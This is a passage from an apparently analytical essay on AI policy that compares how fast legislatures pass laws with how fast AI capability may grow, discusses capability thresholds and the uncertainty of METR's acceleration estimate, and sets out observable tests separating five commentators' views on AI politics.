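| 2 months: the US permitting law, from introduction to signature | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 12 months: an assumed moderately fast law | 8 times | 64 times |
| 24 months: one US Congress | 64 times | about 4,100 times |
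| 40 months: the EU's AI Act, from proposal to law | about 1,000 times | about 1 million times |

The result matters most for laws that apply above a fixed level of capability. If a bill takes a year to pass, lawmakers would have to set the threshold 8 to 64 times above today's best model to keep it above the best model when the law passes. A duty to hire independent auditors or report accidents has no such threshold and would become outdated more slowly. Rules can also take effect long after a law passes. The EU postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027, more than three years after the AI Act became law.

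The larger numbers should not be taken literally, because they assume steady exponential growth and nobody knows what a model "a million times as capable" could do. Measures of capability often track how long a task takes a person, so a 64-fold rise might mean going from one-hour tasks to 64-hour tasks. That would be an enormous advance, but it would not make AI 64 times as dangerous or put 64 times as many people out of work. Narayanan would add that companies may take years to use it.

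The two-month figure is also less certain than the four-month one. It assumes that what METR found at one company holds for the field, and that both measurements concern the same kind of progress. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, "with substantial uncertainty". The four-month column alone shows that a legislature working at its normal speed will be regulating models it has never seen.

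### Where the views disagree

Some of the five views can be true together. Voters could make AI the main issue of 2028 while their representatives write poor laws about it, as both McGuire and Leicht would expect. Other disagreements are about events that people will be able to observe.

| What to watch | If it happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, leading US companies join a project under government direction | Aschenbrenner is right | Security fears produce supervision, but no takeover |
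| In 2028, more voters name AI than the economy in open questions | McGuire is right | AI remains secondary, or voters count it under "jobs" |
| Interest in AI stays high when prices and unemployment improve | AI has become an issue in its own right, contrary to Leicht | Leicht is right that it depends on other grievances |
| Leaders who have understood the warnings adopt binding rules | Segerie is right that belief was the main obstacle | Cost, ideology or legal limits matter more |
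| AI research without people brings a sudden jump in real-world effects | Narayanan and Kapoor's framework no longer fits | Their case for resilience and ordinary lawmaking grows stronger |

The third test will be hard to carry out if AI causes unemployment, because voters' interest in AI and their economic worries would then rise together. The fifth test matters most for timing. If the jump comes, Aschenbrenner and Segerie will have been right that governments needed to act before it, and a legislature that waited for proof would have to respond while the facts were changing fastest.
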